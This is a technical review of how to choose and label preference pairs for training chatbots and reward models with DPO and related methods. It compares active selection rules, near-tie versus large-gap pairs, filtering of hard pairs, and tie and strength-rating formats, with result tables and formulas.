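| Rule | Pairs it favours | Chatbot trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | Large model against small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |
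| Double reverse Thompson | Strong against weak | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Strong against weak | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | Best against worst | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Random | Any | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Double Thompson | Two strong answers | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| InfoMax | Uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| MaxMinLCB | Two strong answers | +0.016 | +0.230 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the chatbot score and 0.02 in the reward-model score as significant. By that standard, the rules that paired strong with weak responses did better than random selection on both scores. The dueling-bandit rules did worse than random selection on the chatbot score. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB also did worse on the reward-model score, but InfoMax scored 0.019 higher than random selection, just short of significance.

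Choosing pairs with large gaps also greatly reduced the number of labels needed. Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two new rules outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the score from the dataset's original pairs. Random selection worked comparatively well for reward models, and Melikidze and colleagues infer that these models benefit more from variety than from large gaps.

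Most of the chatbots' gain came from two of the four tests. Double reverse Thompson sampling scored 0.182 higher than random selection on AlpacaEval 2, which tests general quality, and 0.087 higher on truthfulness, but only 0.031 higher on mathematics and 0.022 higher on instruction following. MaxMin's chatbot followed instructions slightly worse than the starting model. Training on pairs with a large quality gap therefore improves some skills much more than others, perhaps because the best and worst of 30 responses differ more in style and general quality than in whether they follow a specific instruction.

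MaxMin, which always chose the pair with the widest gap in the judge's own scores, scored lower than DeltaUCB on both measures, though only by about the threshold for significance. DeltaUCB's mistakes may have helped by adding variety.

DeltaQwen produced the best chatbot and by far the worst reward model. It is based on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than how good the responses are. A chatbot can improve just by responding less like a small model and more like a large one. A reward model trained on those pairs may learn to tell the two models apart, which helps little when it compares responses from other sources. Melikidze and colleagues likewise attribute the reward model's poor result to the lack of variety.

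### Close, or merely both good?

Melikidze and colleagues conclude that large gaps in quality give a clearer training signal than comparisons between similarly strong answers. But double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB chose pairs in which the responses were close in quality and both were good, and either property could explain the poor results.

If the rejected response is also excellent, DPO pushes the chatbot away from some things it should be doing. Pairing two mediocre responses that are just as close in quality would do less of this harm, but the chatbot would have a worse example to imitate. The pairs of excellent responses may also have been less varied, since the strongest responses to many prompts probably came from the same few models.

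InfoMax's result hints that response strength isn't the whole explanation, because InfoMax doesn't select for good responses, yet its chatbot did as badly as MaxMinLCB's. However, its preferred responses may have been poor, since a model can be very uncertain about a bad response. To separate these explanations, a researcher could keep the preferred response fixed and pair it with a strong, middling or weak rejected response. Repeating this with preferred responses of different quality would show whether a small gap does the same harm at every level of quality.

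The results also depend on the training method. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two alternatives, IPO and SimPO, double Thompson sampling and random selection did very well, but only with large datasets. Strong-against-weak rules were still among the best and needed fewer pairs, though DeltaQwen's advantage disappeared. So DPO causes part of the disadvantage of close pairs, and a developer with plenty of labels could reduce it by changing the training method.

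### Why large predicted gaps can fail

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain over random selection from the method of Muldrew and colleagues, which should have won easily if large gaps work so well. The study tested four chatbots with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with labels from several reward models and versions of GPT-5. Each chatbot generated new responses during training, and the win rate measured how often a judge preferred the trained chatbot's responses to those of its starting model.

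Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, chatbot and judge. It was ahead in all six combinations judged by GPT-5 models, by 3 to 19 percentage points. Each average came from only three runs, and many of the differences across the 27 combinations were small.

Oh and colleagues call the active method "uncertainty-based", but it uses uncertainty only to choose prompts. Among the responses to those prompts, it selects the pairs with the largest predicted gaps, so its failure is not evidence against selecting near ties.

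Oh and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the success of large quality gaps in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, but the two studies had different candidate responses. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a response from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, whereas Oh and colleagues had only responses from the chatbot in training, which probably varied less in quality.

The experiments also based their predicted gaps on different measures. DPO's implied reward measures how much training has changed the probability of a response. A large gap can therefore mean that the chatbot has already learned the preference, so another label would teach it little. The implied reward also adds up changes over all the words, so many small changes can produce a large gap between two long responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* instead used a separate ensemble of reward models to estimate quality and the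 uncertainty of those estimates.

Active selection sometimes prevented a chatbot from collapsing, but not reliably. On harmlessness, Gemma chatbots trained on randomly selected pairs lost an average of 10 to 12 points on general ability tests with two of the judges, while those trained on actively selected pairs lost almost nothing. In one run that collapsed, the chatbot ended up giving only empty responses, and the judge still preferred them to the starting model's answers over 70% of the time. But on general instructions, a Llama chatbot lost 9 points on average with active selection and gained 1 with random selection.

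Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle of choosing pairs and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Oh and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify, which is true when an AI judge can label a pair almost instantly. But if human annotators need a minute per pair, a batch of 64 takes them over an hour, so three more minutes of computing would be worthwhile if it reduced the number of labels needed even slightly. Active selection didn't reliably reduce that number, which is a larger problem than the computing time.

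*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems with the large-gap rule, and an alternative that worked better. It compared four selection methods on summarising Reddit posts and answering long questions, choosing 50 pairs per round from 3,000 candidates. Muldrew and colleagues' large-gap rule worked well for a Gemma chatbot but did worse than random selection for Llama 2. Lin and colleagues suggest that the large-gap pairs were useful while the chatbot's predictions were poor, but no longer improved it once it ranked them correctly. This matches the DPO weight, which is only 0.02 for a correct prediction at a gap of 4.

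Their own method ignores the predicted gap. For each response, it calculates how changing the chatbot's parameters would change the implied reward. The difference between the two responses is a vector $g$, which plays the role of the feature difference $z$. The score for a pair is

$$\sqrt{g^{\top} V^{-1} g}$$

where $V$ adds up $gg^{\top}$ over the pairs already selected. The score is high if the two responses would affect the chatbot differently, in a way that earlier pairs have not covered. Lin and colleagues also scale the gradients to a standard size so that response length doesn't dominate the choice.

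This method produced higher-scoring responses than random selection and the other rules across the chatbots and tasks tested, although the final scores were close in some cases. This result and those for D-optimal selection suggest that choosing pairs for the variety of differences between their responses is more reliable than choosing them for a small or large predicted gap.

Lin and colleagues also found that the best data depends on the chatbot. They made two versions of one Gemma model by fine-tuning it on separate halves of a dataset, then trained each version separately on three sets of comparisons. The set that gave one version its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. Pairs selected for one chatbot may therefore be a poor choice for another.

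### Where near ties do win

Choosing near ties has produced the best results in a different problem, ranking students' work when teachers compare two pieces at a time. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated 5 to 25 pieces of known quality and measured the share of all pairs that ended up in the wrong order. Entropy selection, which chooses the pair whose winner is least certain, gave the most accurate rankings at low and moderate levels of noise.

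Theory predicts this result. Each essay has its own unknown score and shares no features with the others, whereas two chatbot responses can be near-copies. The vector $z$ for a comparison has a 1 for one essay, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere, so its length is the same for every pair. Apart from what earlier answers have already established, the information in a question therefore depends only on $p(1-p)$, which is highest for near ties. Near ties also suit the goal, because the order of two essays is most often in doubt when they are close.

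The advantage disappeared at the highest noise level, where a teacher would prefer the better of two essays 15 marks apart only about 86% of the time. At that level, a rule designed to spread the estimated scores apart, relative to their uncertainty, ranked the essays more accurately. With ten essays and 100 comparisons, it typically put 3 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4 for entropy. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that entropy was selecting pairs that were uncertain because of noise. Entropy still gave better estimates of how uncertain each essay's rank was.

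They also replaced 30% of the answers with coin tosses at a moderate noise level, and the accuracy of entropy selection hardly changed. This suggests that entropy selection can tolerate some careless answers. But the coin tosses were equally likely on every pair, so the experiment doesn't test what would happen if teachers became more careless as the essays became more alike.

### Labels that don't come from people

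None of these experiments on language models had people label the selected pairs, mostly for practical reasons. Each rule picks different pairs, and each round of training can produce new responses, so a fair comparison of several rules needs new labels for every run. Muldrew and colleagues say that using people would have been impractical.

AI judges don't get tired or bored, and judging a near tie takes them about as much computation as judging an obvious choice. If close pairs make people slower or more careless over a long session, that effect won't appear in these experiments. The results may therefore make entropy selection look better than it would be with human annotators.

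People and reward models could also differ in their errors on individual pairs. People often choose the worse response when the gap in quality is small, but a reward model that always prefers the response it scores higher makes no such random errors by its own standard. Toner and colleagues pointed out that in travel surveys, close choices are most informative when the respondent never makes mistakes.

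An AI judge can still have a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for long responses, which would mostly affect its labels for near ties. A chatbot trained on those labels would learn to write longer responses, which would score better on a test that used the same judge. So AI labels could make near ties look more or less useful for training than human labels would, depending on the judge and the test.

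Muldrew and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges by asking each to label the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its choice over 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 60%, so they used GPT-4. In the study of people's own ChatGPT histories, participants repeated only 59% of their slight preferences. The two studies used different pairs, but human labels on close pairs may be closer in consistency to GPT-3.5's than to GPT-4's.

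The choice of annotator can also change which selection rule performs better. In the harmlessness tests by Oh and colleagues, active selection had a higher average win rate than random selection for all three chatbots when a reward model called Beaver supplied the labels, but a lower one for all three when GPT-5-mini supplied them.

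## Training experiments: dropping hard pairs after labelling

A developer who already has 60,000 labelled pairs no longer has to consider annotators' time or patience, only which pairs improve the model. A filter applied at this stage can also use the labels, which don't exist yet when queries are chosen. It can therefore separate pairs the model scores as nearly equal from pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label, and much of the evidence against hard pairs depends on this distinction.

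### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues found that models learn preference pairs in much the same order every time, and they used this to build a filter called Selective DPO. They split a dataset in half at random, train a model with DPO on each half, and have each model predict the labels in the other half. They do this three times, so every pair gets three predictions from models that never trained on it. A pair's difficulty is its average validation loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the pair's label. The loss is 0.13 if $p$ is 88%, 0.69 if it is 50%, and 2.1 if it is 12%. They train the final chatbot only on the pairs with the lowest average losses.

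The experiments covered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets: UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs, and a cleaner set of about 7,000. Every model did better when trained on the easiest 50–60% of the pairs than on all of them. On UltraFeedback, including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4%. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as presenting them from easiest to hardest, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

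They then compared Selective DPO with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, using the easiest half of the pairs:

| Starting model and method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral, DPO with disputed labels flipped | 13.1% | 15.4% | 10.9% |
| Mistral, Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3, DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
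| Llama 3, DPO with disputed labels flipped | 15.9% | 19.1% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3, Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

Gao and colleagues report a gain of 9–16%, which is the percentage-point rise in the first column. After adjusting for length, the gain is 7 to 12 points, and they acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. They tuned the learning rate for their own method but took the scores for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper, so tuning could explain some of the difference.

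GPT-4 models judged the responses behind this table. A reward model called ArmoRM judged those in the experiments on difficulty, including the one in which larger models could use a larger share of the data. If ArmoRM rewards the same obvious qualities that make a pair easy, it will overrate chatbots trained on easy pairs. The exact shares are therefore less certain than the overall benefit.

### What a high loss can mean

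A pair can have a high loss because the responses are nearly equal and the label was close to a coin toss. The loss can also be high because one response is clearly better but the label is wrong, or because the label is right but depends on something the model can't detect, such as a false step in a long proof. Only pairs of the first kind provide evidence about near ties.

A loss above 0.69 means that the model preferred the rejected response. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO agreed with 71% of held-out labels. If the models that Gao and colleagues used did about as well, about 29% of the pairs had a loss above 0.69. Those pairs, where the model disagreed with the label, would make up nearly three fifths of the half that Selective DPO removes.

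Gao and colleagues think that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity, partly because flipping the labels on the hardest 40% didn't help. But they ran that test on the smaller, cleaner dataset, where wrong labels should be rarer. Hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs. The flipped-label rows in the table come from a more targeted test on UltraFeedback, which flipped only the labels that conflicted with ArmoRM's scores. That gained less than a point on every measure. This is better evidence that wrong labels aren't the main cause, provided that ArmoRM's scores correctly identified the wrong labels.

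The useful share grows with model size, which fits the idea that responses in hard pairs differ in subtle but real ways, since a larger model can detect more of these differences. A larger model might also just tolerate bad labels better.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, come closer to separating near ties from wrong labels. They trained a chatbot with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs at a time, chosen by the gap between the labelled winner and the labelled loser. They measured the gap in two ways, with a strong reward model and with the implicit reward of a small chatbot that had already trained on some of the data. GPT-4 judged the results:

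| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Reward model strongly agrees with label | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward model sees a near tie | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward model strongly disagrees | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Small chatbot strongly agrees with label | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
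| Small chatbot sees a near tie | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Small chatbot strongly disagrees | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |

Models trained on predicted near ties did 3 to 10 points worse than models trained on random pairs, and models trained on pairs with a contradicted label did 14 to 57 points worse. A filter that removes both kinds of pair will therefore get most of its benefit from removing the contradicted labels, so its success is little evidence about whether the near ties were useful. Some of the contradicted labels may reflect real preferences, because human annotators labelled the summaries and dialogues and could have tastes that GPT-4 doesn't share.

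Training loss fell as quickly on the contradicted pairs as on pairs whose labels the measures supported, but it stayed high on the near ties. A chatbot can apparently learn a reversed preference easily, which is evidence against lack of capacity being the whole explanation. However, these training sets contained only contradicted pairs, which might be harder to fit when mixed with thousands of ordinary ones.

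Both problems can occur in the same dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked several datasets with an independent reward model, which scored the rejected response higher in a noticeable number of pairs. In HelpSteer, most of the score gaps between paired responses were also close to zero.

### The delta learning hypothesis

If near ties do somewhat worse than random pairs, a larger gap in quality must help. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that the gap accounts for nearly all the benefit of training on a pair, and that a chatbot can improve by learning from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it already writes.

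The first experiment measured how many bold section headings a Llama chatbot used, which averaged 5.9 per response before training. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO to train it to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81, and the chatbot turned nearly every word into a heading. Training it to prefer two over three lowered the average to 1.1. When both responses had three headings, the average stayed at about 6. DPO moved the average in the direction of the preference and past the number of headings in either response, while pairs with equal numbers taught the chatbot nothing about headings.

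Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to an 8-billion-parameter chatbot from Tülu 3, an openly documented training project. Tülu 3's own comparisons used responses from models with up to about 70 billion parameters, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost around $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired a small model's response with one from an even smaller model and always labelled the response from the larger of the two as better.

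| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B preferred to Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The project's own comparisons | 63.0 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores only 57.5 on these benchmarks, yet its responses helped raise the chatbot's score to 63.4. The labels were also noisy, and GPT-4o agreed with only 80.5% of them.

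Geng and colleagues explain this with a proof for logistic regression. They treat each model as a direction and measure its skill by the cosine of its angle to the true direction. Suppose the student scores 0.8 and its two teachers score 0.5 and 0.3. Moving towards either teacher could make the student worse, but training on the pair moves it towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The difference between the teachers has a component of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 along the true direction. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' mistakes. In many dimensions, these mistakes are almost unrelated to the student's own, so they do little harm for a while.

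The useful part of the signal is proportional to the gap between the teachers' scores. If they scored 0.50 and 0.48, the useful part would be a tenth as large, while their unrelated mistakes would be about as large as before. In this model, nearly equal teachers give poor training data even when every label is as intended.

### How wide a gap is enough

Geng and colleagues also trained the same chatbot on each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Its performance improved with the average gap in quality, measured on GPT-4o's scale from 1 to 5, up to a gap of about 0.55, and wider gaps brought no further benefit. The 0.55 figure is an average over thousands of prompts, and individual pairs could be close or even reversed, so it isn't a threshold for accepting or rejecting a single pair.

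Two of the pairings made the chatbot worse than before training. In both, the preferred responses came from the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, and the rejected ones came from another strong model. The gaps in quality were small, but even the rejected responses were much better than anything the chatbot could write, so DPO was training it to avoid good behaviour.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, drew both responses in each pair from the chatbot being trained. They generated 200 responses per prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and selected responses at seven score levels: the best, the worst, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained a separate chatbot on each of the 21 pairings of levels. When the preferred response was two standard deviations above the mean, a Llama chatbot's length-adjusted win rate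 was 34.6% if the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean and 48.2% if it was two below.

Pairing the best of the 200 with the worst scored about 3 points lower than the best combination. Those pairs had the lowest training loss, which suggests the chatbot was overfitting to them. None of the combinations made a chatbot worse than its starting point, so the chatbots still learned something from the close pairs.

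Xiao and colleagues use the worst of five random responses as the rejected one, to approximate a response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The rule still worked well, so the exact size of the gap probably doesn't matter much. The right size also varies with the data. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which reduces the influence of pairs that the chatbot already separates widely, needed different cut-offs for datasets with narrow and wide gaps. With the wrong cut-off, one chatbot began to repeat itself.

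Advice to keep large gaps and advice to keep small ones can both be right if they refer to different gaps. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, found that keeping pairs with a large gap in a reward model's scores improved training, and so did keeping pairs with a small gap according to the chatbot itself. They combined the two:

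$$\text{score} = |\text{reward model's gap}| - |\text{chatbot's gap}|$$

The score is high when the gap between the two responses is large according to the reward model but still small according to the chatbot. Training on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points for one chatbot and 6.2 for another, and it also beat selecting pairs by either gap alone. Robotics researchers arrived at a similar rule, which was to ask questions that the person can answer easily but whose answers the robot can't predict.

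Ignoring the direction of each gap can change which pairs count as valuable. In one pair, the reward model's gap was 6.2 in favour of a wrong answer, and the chatbot's was 5.5 in favour of the right one. The difference between the gaps is 11.7 with signs, which would put the pair among the most valuable in the dataset, but 0.7 without signs, which is below average. When the labels come from a fallible reward model, the confident mistakes that Muldrew and colleagues were looking for may be the reward model's rather than the chatbot's.

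Theory hasn't settled the matter. Huang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where the true rewards are known, choosing the pairs with the largest mismatch more than halves the number of training steps. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) instead recommends pairs in which one response has both a much higher reward and a much higher probability under the chatbot. However, its theorem compares upper limits on the error, and a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee faster learning.

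### Experiments in which hard pairs helped

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used a chatbot that had already been through preference training to measure how hard each pair was, then kept only the hardest 10%. They trained reward models on those pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which includes a set of deliberately tricky chat comparisons.

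| Dataset | Tricky chat: random 10% | Tricky chat: hardest 10% | Tricky chat: all pairs | Reasoning: random 10% | Reasoning: hardest 10% | Reasoning: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 51.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 55.3% | 56.2% |
| Skywork | 64.3% | 77.9% | 68.9% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 59.8% | 64.3% | 60.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 69.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 77.2% |

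Training on the hardest pairs gave better results on tricky chat than training on random pairs for all four datasets, by up to 14 points, but worse results on reasoning for three of them. Chatbots trained with DPO on the hardest pairs also scored about one point higher than those trained on random pairs, after adjusting for length.

Qi and colleagues' rule ranks pairs by the signed gap, so it first selects the pairs on which their chatbot most strongly contradicts the label. This doesn't match their justification for the rule, which is that near ties have the most uncertain outcomes. If the chatbot disagreed with more than 10% of the labels, which is likely for most of these datasets, every pair they kept was a disagreement and the near ties went unused. Their results are therefore poor evidence about near ties, though they are good evidence that some hard pairs are valuable.

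Qi and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Deng and colleagues, whose contradicted pairs were by far the worst. Deng and colleagues measured disagreement with a small chatbot trained on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset, so a contradicted label was one that went against the dataset's general pattern. Qi and colleagues' chatbot had more extensive preference training, and the labels it disagreed with may have reflected things it had never learned. This is a guess, and Qi and colleagues report that other chatbots also worked for selecting pairs.

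In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), prompts whose responses were good and similar in quality gave the best results. The researchers set aside the third of prompts whose responses varied most in quality and split the rest by average quality. After DPO training, a Llama chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval was 17.7% with the good, similar responses, 13.5% with random data and 8.6% with the varied responses. The choice of data made almost no difference for a Mistral chatbot.

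The quality of the responses seems to explain this result better than their similarity. Under two of the researchers' three scoring methods, prompts with similar but poor responses did worse than prompts with varied responses. Melikidze and colleagues got bad results from pairs of strong responses, but their rules were designed to pick the best two of 30. Here, "similar" meant only that a prompt was outside the most varied third, so many pairs would still have had a real gap in quality.

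### Judging responses and writing them

In the tests of DPO, training mostly worked better on pairs with a clear gap in quality, while the best results for hard pairs come from a reward model. Chittepu and colleagues found a similar split among chatbots trained with DPO. Such a chatbot can also judge responses, because its implicit reward ranks them, so they measured how well each one judged and how well it wrote.

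The method compares two labelled pairs to find which has the wider gap between its responses. The chatbot is then trained to separate the responses in that pair by at least as much as those in the other. One version used every labelled pair equally often as the wider pair. The other matched pairs at random, so a pair with a wider gap than 90% of the others would be the wider pair 90% of the time, and one with a wider gap than only 10% would be the wider pair 10% of the time. The pair with the wider gap therefore got nine times as much training.

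| Training method | Held-out labels predicted | Responses preferred to ordinary DPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | (baseline) |
| Equal use of weak and strong preferences | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| More use of strong preferences | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The chatbot trained with equal weight on weak and strong preferences ranked held-out pairs much more accurately than the version that favoured strong preferences, but it wrote slightly worse responses. Chittepu and colleagues found that it was more accurate on close pairs and somewhat less accurate on clear ones, and they suspect it was fitting noise. It also did worse on RewardBench's reasoning questions, so its higher accuracy didn't extend to every kind of response.

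DPO and reward models train with the same form of loss, so the difference must come from what a label changes. In DPO, a label changes the chatbot's probabilities, which add up to one over all possible responses. The loss depends only on the gap between the two compared responses, so it falls even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Geng and colleagues saw both drop in the two pairings that made their chatbot worse. If both responses were good, the chatbot becomes less likely to write either, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has compared. Lowering both scores in a reward model by the same amount has no such effect, because their ranking stays the same.

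DPO can also give large weights to differences that hardly matter. In an example from *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026), the model gives the better option a 50% chance in a pair with a large quality gap and an 8% chance in a pair with a negligible one. The training weights are 0.5 and 0.92, so the model changes almost twice as much for the near tie. The paper proposes multiplying each weight by a function of the true gap.

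A reward model has to keep working as the chatbot improves. Suppose it learned from pairs in which only one response was fluent and complete. Soon nearly all of the chatbot's responses will be fluent and complete, and the reward model will have little basis for choosing between one with a correct citation and one with an invented citation. This would explain why always pairing a large Qwen model's response with a small one's gave Melikidze and colleagues their best chatbot and their worst reward model. But their reward models also did badly when trained mainly on pairs of strong responses, so close pairs are at most part of what a reward model needs.

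*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) argues that a reward model needs large gaps between paired responses and training comparisons that connect to the responses it will later score. In a test with 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, SHP had the best connections to the test responses, but UltraFeedback gave the highest accuracy because its gaps were much larger. The test responses also came from UltraFeedback, which may also have raised its accuracy.

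The reward-model tests in these studies all used fixed sets of responses. None of the studies used a reward model in reinforcement learning to see whether training on hard pairs had made it more difficult to exploit.

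## Studies of answer formats: ties, strength ratings and repeated labels

A choice between two responses forces annotators to name a winner even when they see no difference. Developers can instead allow ties, ask how much better the winner is, or collect several labels on the same pair. The answer format affects how much information a near tie provides, and therefore whether near ties are worth asking about.

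### A button for "about equal"

Suppose an annotator senses the quality gap with some random error and calls a tie whenever the sensed difference is smaller than a threshold $\delta$. If the errors follow the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, then

$$P(A) = \sigma(\text{gap} - \delta), \qquad P(B) = \sigma(-\text{gap} - \delta), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

where the gap is A's reward minus B's. With $\delta = 0$ nobody calls a tie, and this is the Bradley-Terry model again. With $\delta = 1$ it gives these answers:

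| Quality gap | Picks the better option | Calls a tie | Picks the worse option | Picks the worse option if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% for A | 46% | 27% for B | (neither is worse) |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 27% |
| 2 | 73% | 22% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

A threshold of 1 is plausible for people. In the DAPPER study of walking robots, people couldn't decide on about 60% of the closest pairs. If those pairs were exact ties, the threshold would be about 1.4.

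Bıyık and colleagues gave their simulated robot owners this button, with $\delta = 1$, and it reduced wrong answers on all four tasks. The model guarantees this reduction, since it turns more than half of the wrong answers at a gap of 2 into ties. More interestingly, the robots also learned faster. When the researchers threw away the "about equal" answers, learning slowed on three of the four tasks, so the ties contained information. The button also helped when each simulated owner had a different threshold that the robot didn't know. But the real people in their user study always had to pick one option, so these results don't show how people would use the button.

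Forcing a choice can also distort the estimated gaps. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that people who would have called a tie choose at random when forced to pick. With $\delta = 1$, a reward model would then estimate a gap of 2 as 1.67 and a gap of 0.2 as 0.16. Their correction subtracts this bias during training. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, it raised a very small model's accuracy from 53% to 60%, and AI judges preferred a larger chatbot trained with the correction to one trained with ordinary DPO 54–56% of the time. The bias exists only if people do guess. Someone forced to choose may instead follow a faint sense of which response is better, and then the Bradley-Terry estimate is correct.

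Pressing the tie button takes almost no effort, so it is also the easiest way for annotators to avoid thinking. An annotator with a threshold of 3 would call a tie on 72% of pairs with a gap of 2, and fitting a model with an assumed threshold of 1 would underestimate those gaps. Thresholds can differ a lot. When Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two AI judges which of the roughly 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs were equally good, one marked 847 and the other 3,553. A developer can catch overuse by including some pairs with an obvious winner and checking how often each annotator calls those a tie.

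### Training on ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested whether near ties do less harm when they are labelled as ties in the training data. They had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a near tie. Adding the near ties to ordinary DPO training, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the trained model's translations worse. Adding them as ties to two versions of DPO with a built-in tie model did not. The models trained this way also stayed closer to the starting model. The same pattern held for summarizing Reddit posts.

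The difference arises because a win label always pushes the two rewards apart, while a tie label pulls them together. A chatbot trained only on clear pairs gave one response a near-certain chance of winning on most new near ties, and the reward gaps it implied for these pairs had a standard deviation of up to 13. With one of the tie models, the standard deviation fell to 1.3. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes the same problem in reward models for video, where ordinary training often gives tied pairs sizeable reward gaps and a tie model keeps those gaps near zero.

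This is good evidence for labelling near ties as ties if a developer already has them, but weaker evidence for collecting them. In the translation tests, adding near ties doubled the number of pairs and reduced drift from the starting model, but the best quality was about the same as with clear pairs alone. The ties also came from automatic scores, so the experiment doesn't include the mistakes people make with a tie button.

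A simpler method is to count a tie as half a win for each side. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that this can work well for estimating how strong the competitors are, but not for predicting how often they will tie. *RENEW* (2026) trained models to predict what happens in simple puzzle games, and compared this method with leaving ties out. The differences were small, and neither method was consistently better. In that study, a tie meant two predictions had exactly the same error.

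Ties may be more useful when the responses are very different. If annotators repeatedly call a long answer and a short one equal, a reward model trained on those labels should be less likely to favour length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reports a result by Moya and colleagues that training DPO on ties makes it rely less overall on such misleading cues.

A rating of "equal" can also hide a trade-off. *EditReward* (2025), on image editing, found that when two images tied, each was often better on a different dimension. It turns each such tie into two training examples with opposite winners, and reports smoother training as a result. For a model that gives each image a single score, though, two opposite labels have the same effect as counting the tie as half a win for each side. To capture the trade-off, a developer would need to keep the separate judgments and train a score for each dimension.

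Some ties should be left out of the training data. *SoliReward* (2025) trains a video reward model on ties between two good videos, to stop it from giving one a much higher score for no good reason. The paper also warns that wrongly treating two videos as tied makes the model worse at telling videos apart.

### Strength ratings

The simplest way to train on ratings such as "slightly better" and "much better" is to add a margin $m$ to the reward model's loss:

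$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

A developer sets a larger margin $m$ for pairs rated "much better". If the model's reward gap is 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 1.31 with a margin of 2, so training keeps widening that gap for the strongly rated pair. A fixed margin gives the same formula as a win in the tie model, with $m$ in place of $\delta$.

An ordinal model instead treats the ratings as steps on a scale. The annotator senses a difference, and thresholds determine which step it falls on, just as $\delta$ determines whether it counts as a tie. This makes it possible to calculate how much information each format provides at different quality gaps. The table gives the coefficient of the squared feature difference in the Fisher information. For a plain choice, this coefficient is $p(1-p)$. The four-step rating has "slightly better" and "much better"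 for each side, and annotators choose "much better" when the sensed difference exceeds 2.

| Quality gap | Plain choice | Tie button, threshold 1 | Tie button, threshold 3 | Four-step rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.287 | 0.086 | 0.295 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.273 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.197 | 0.105 |

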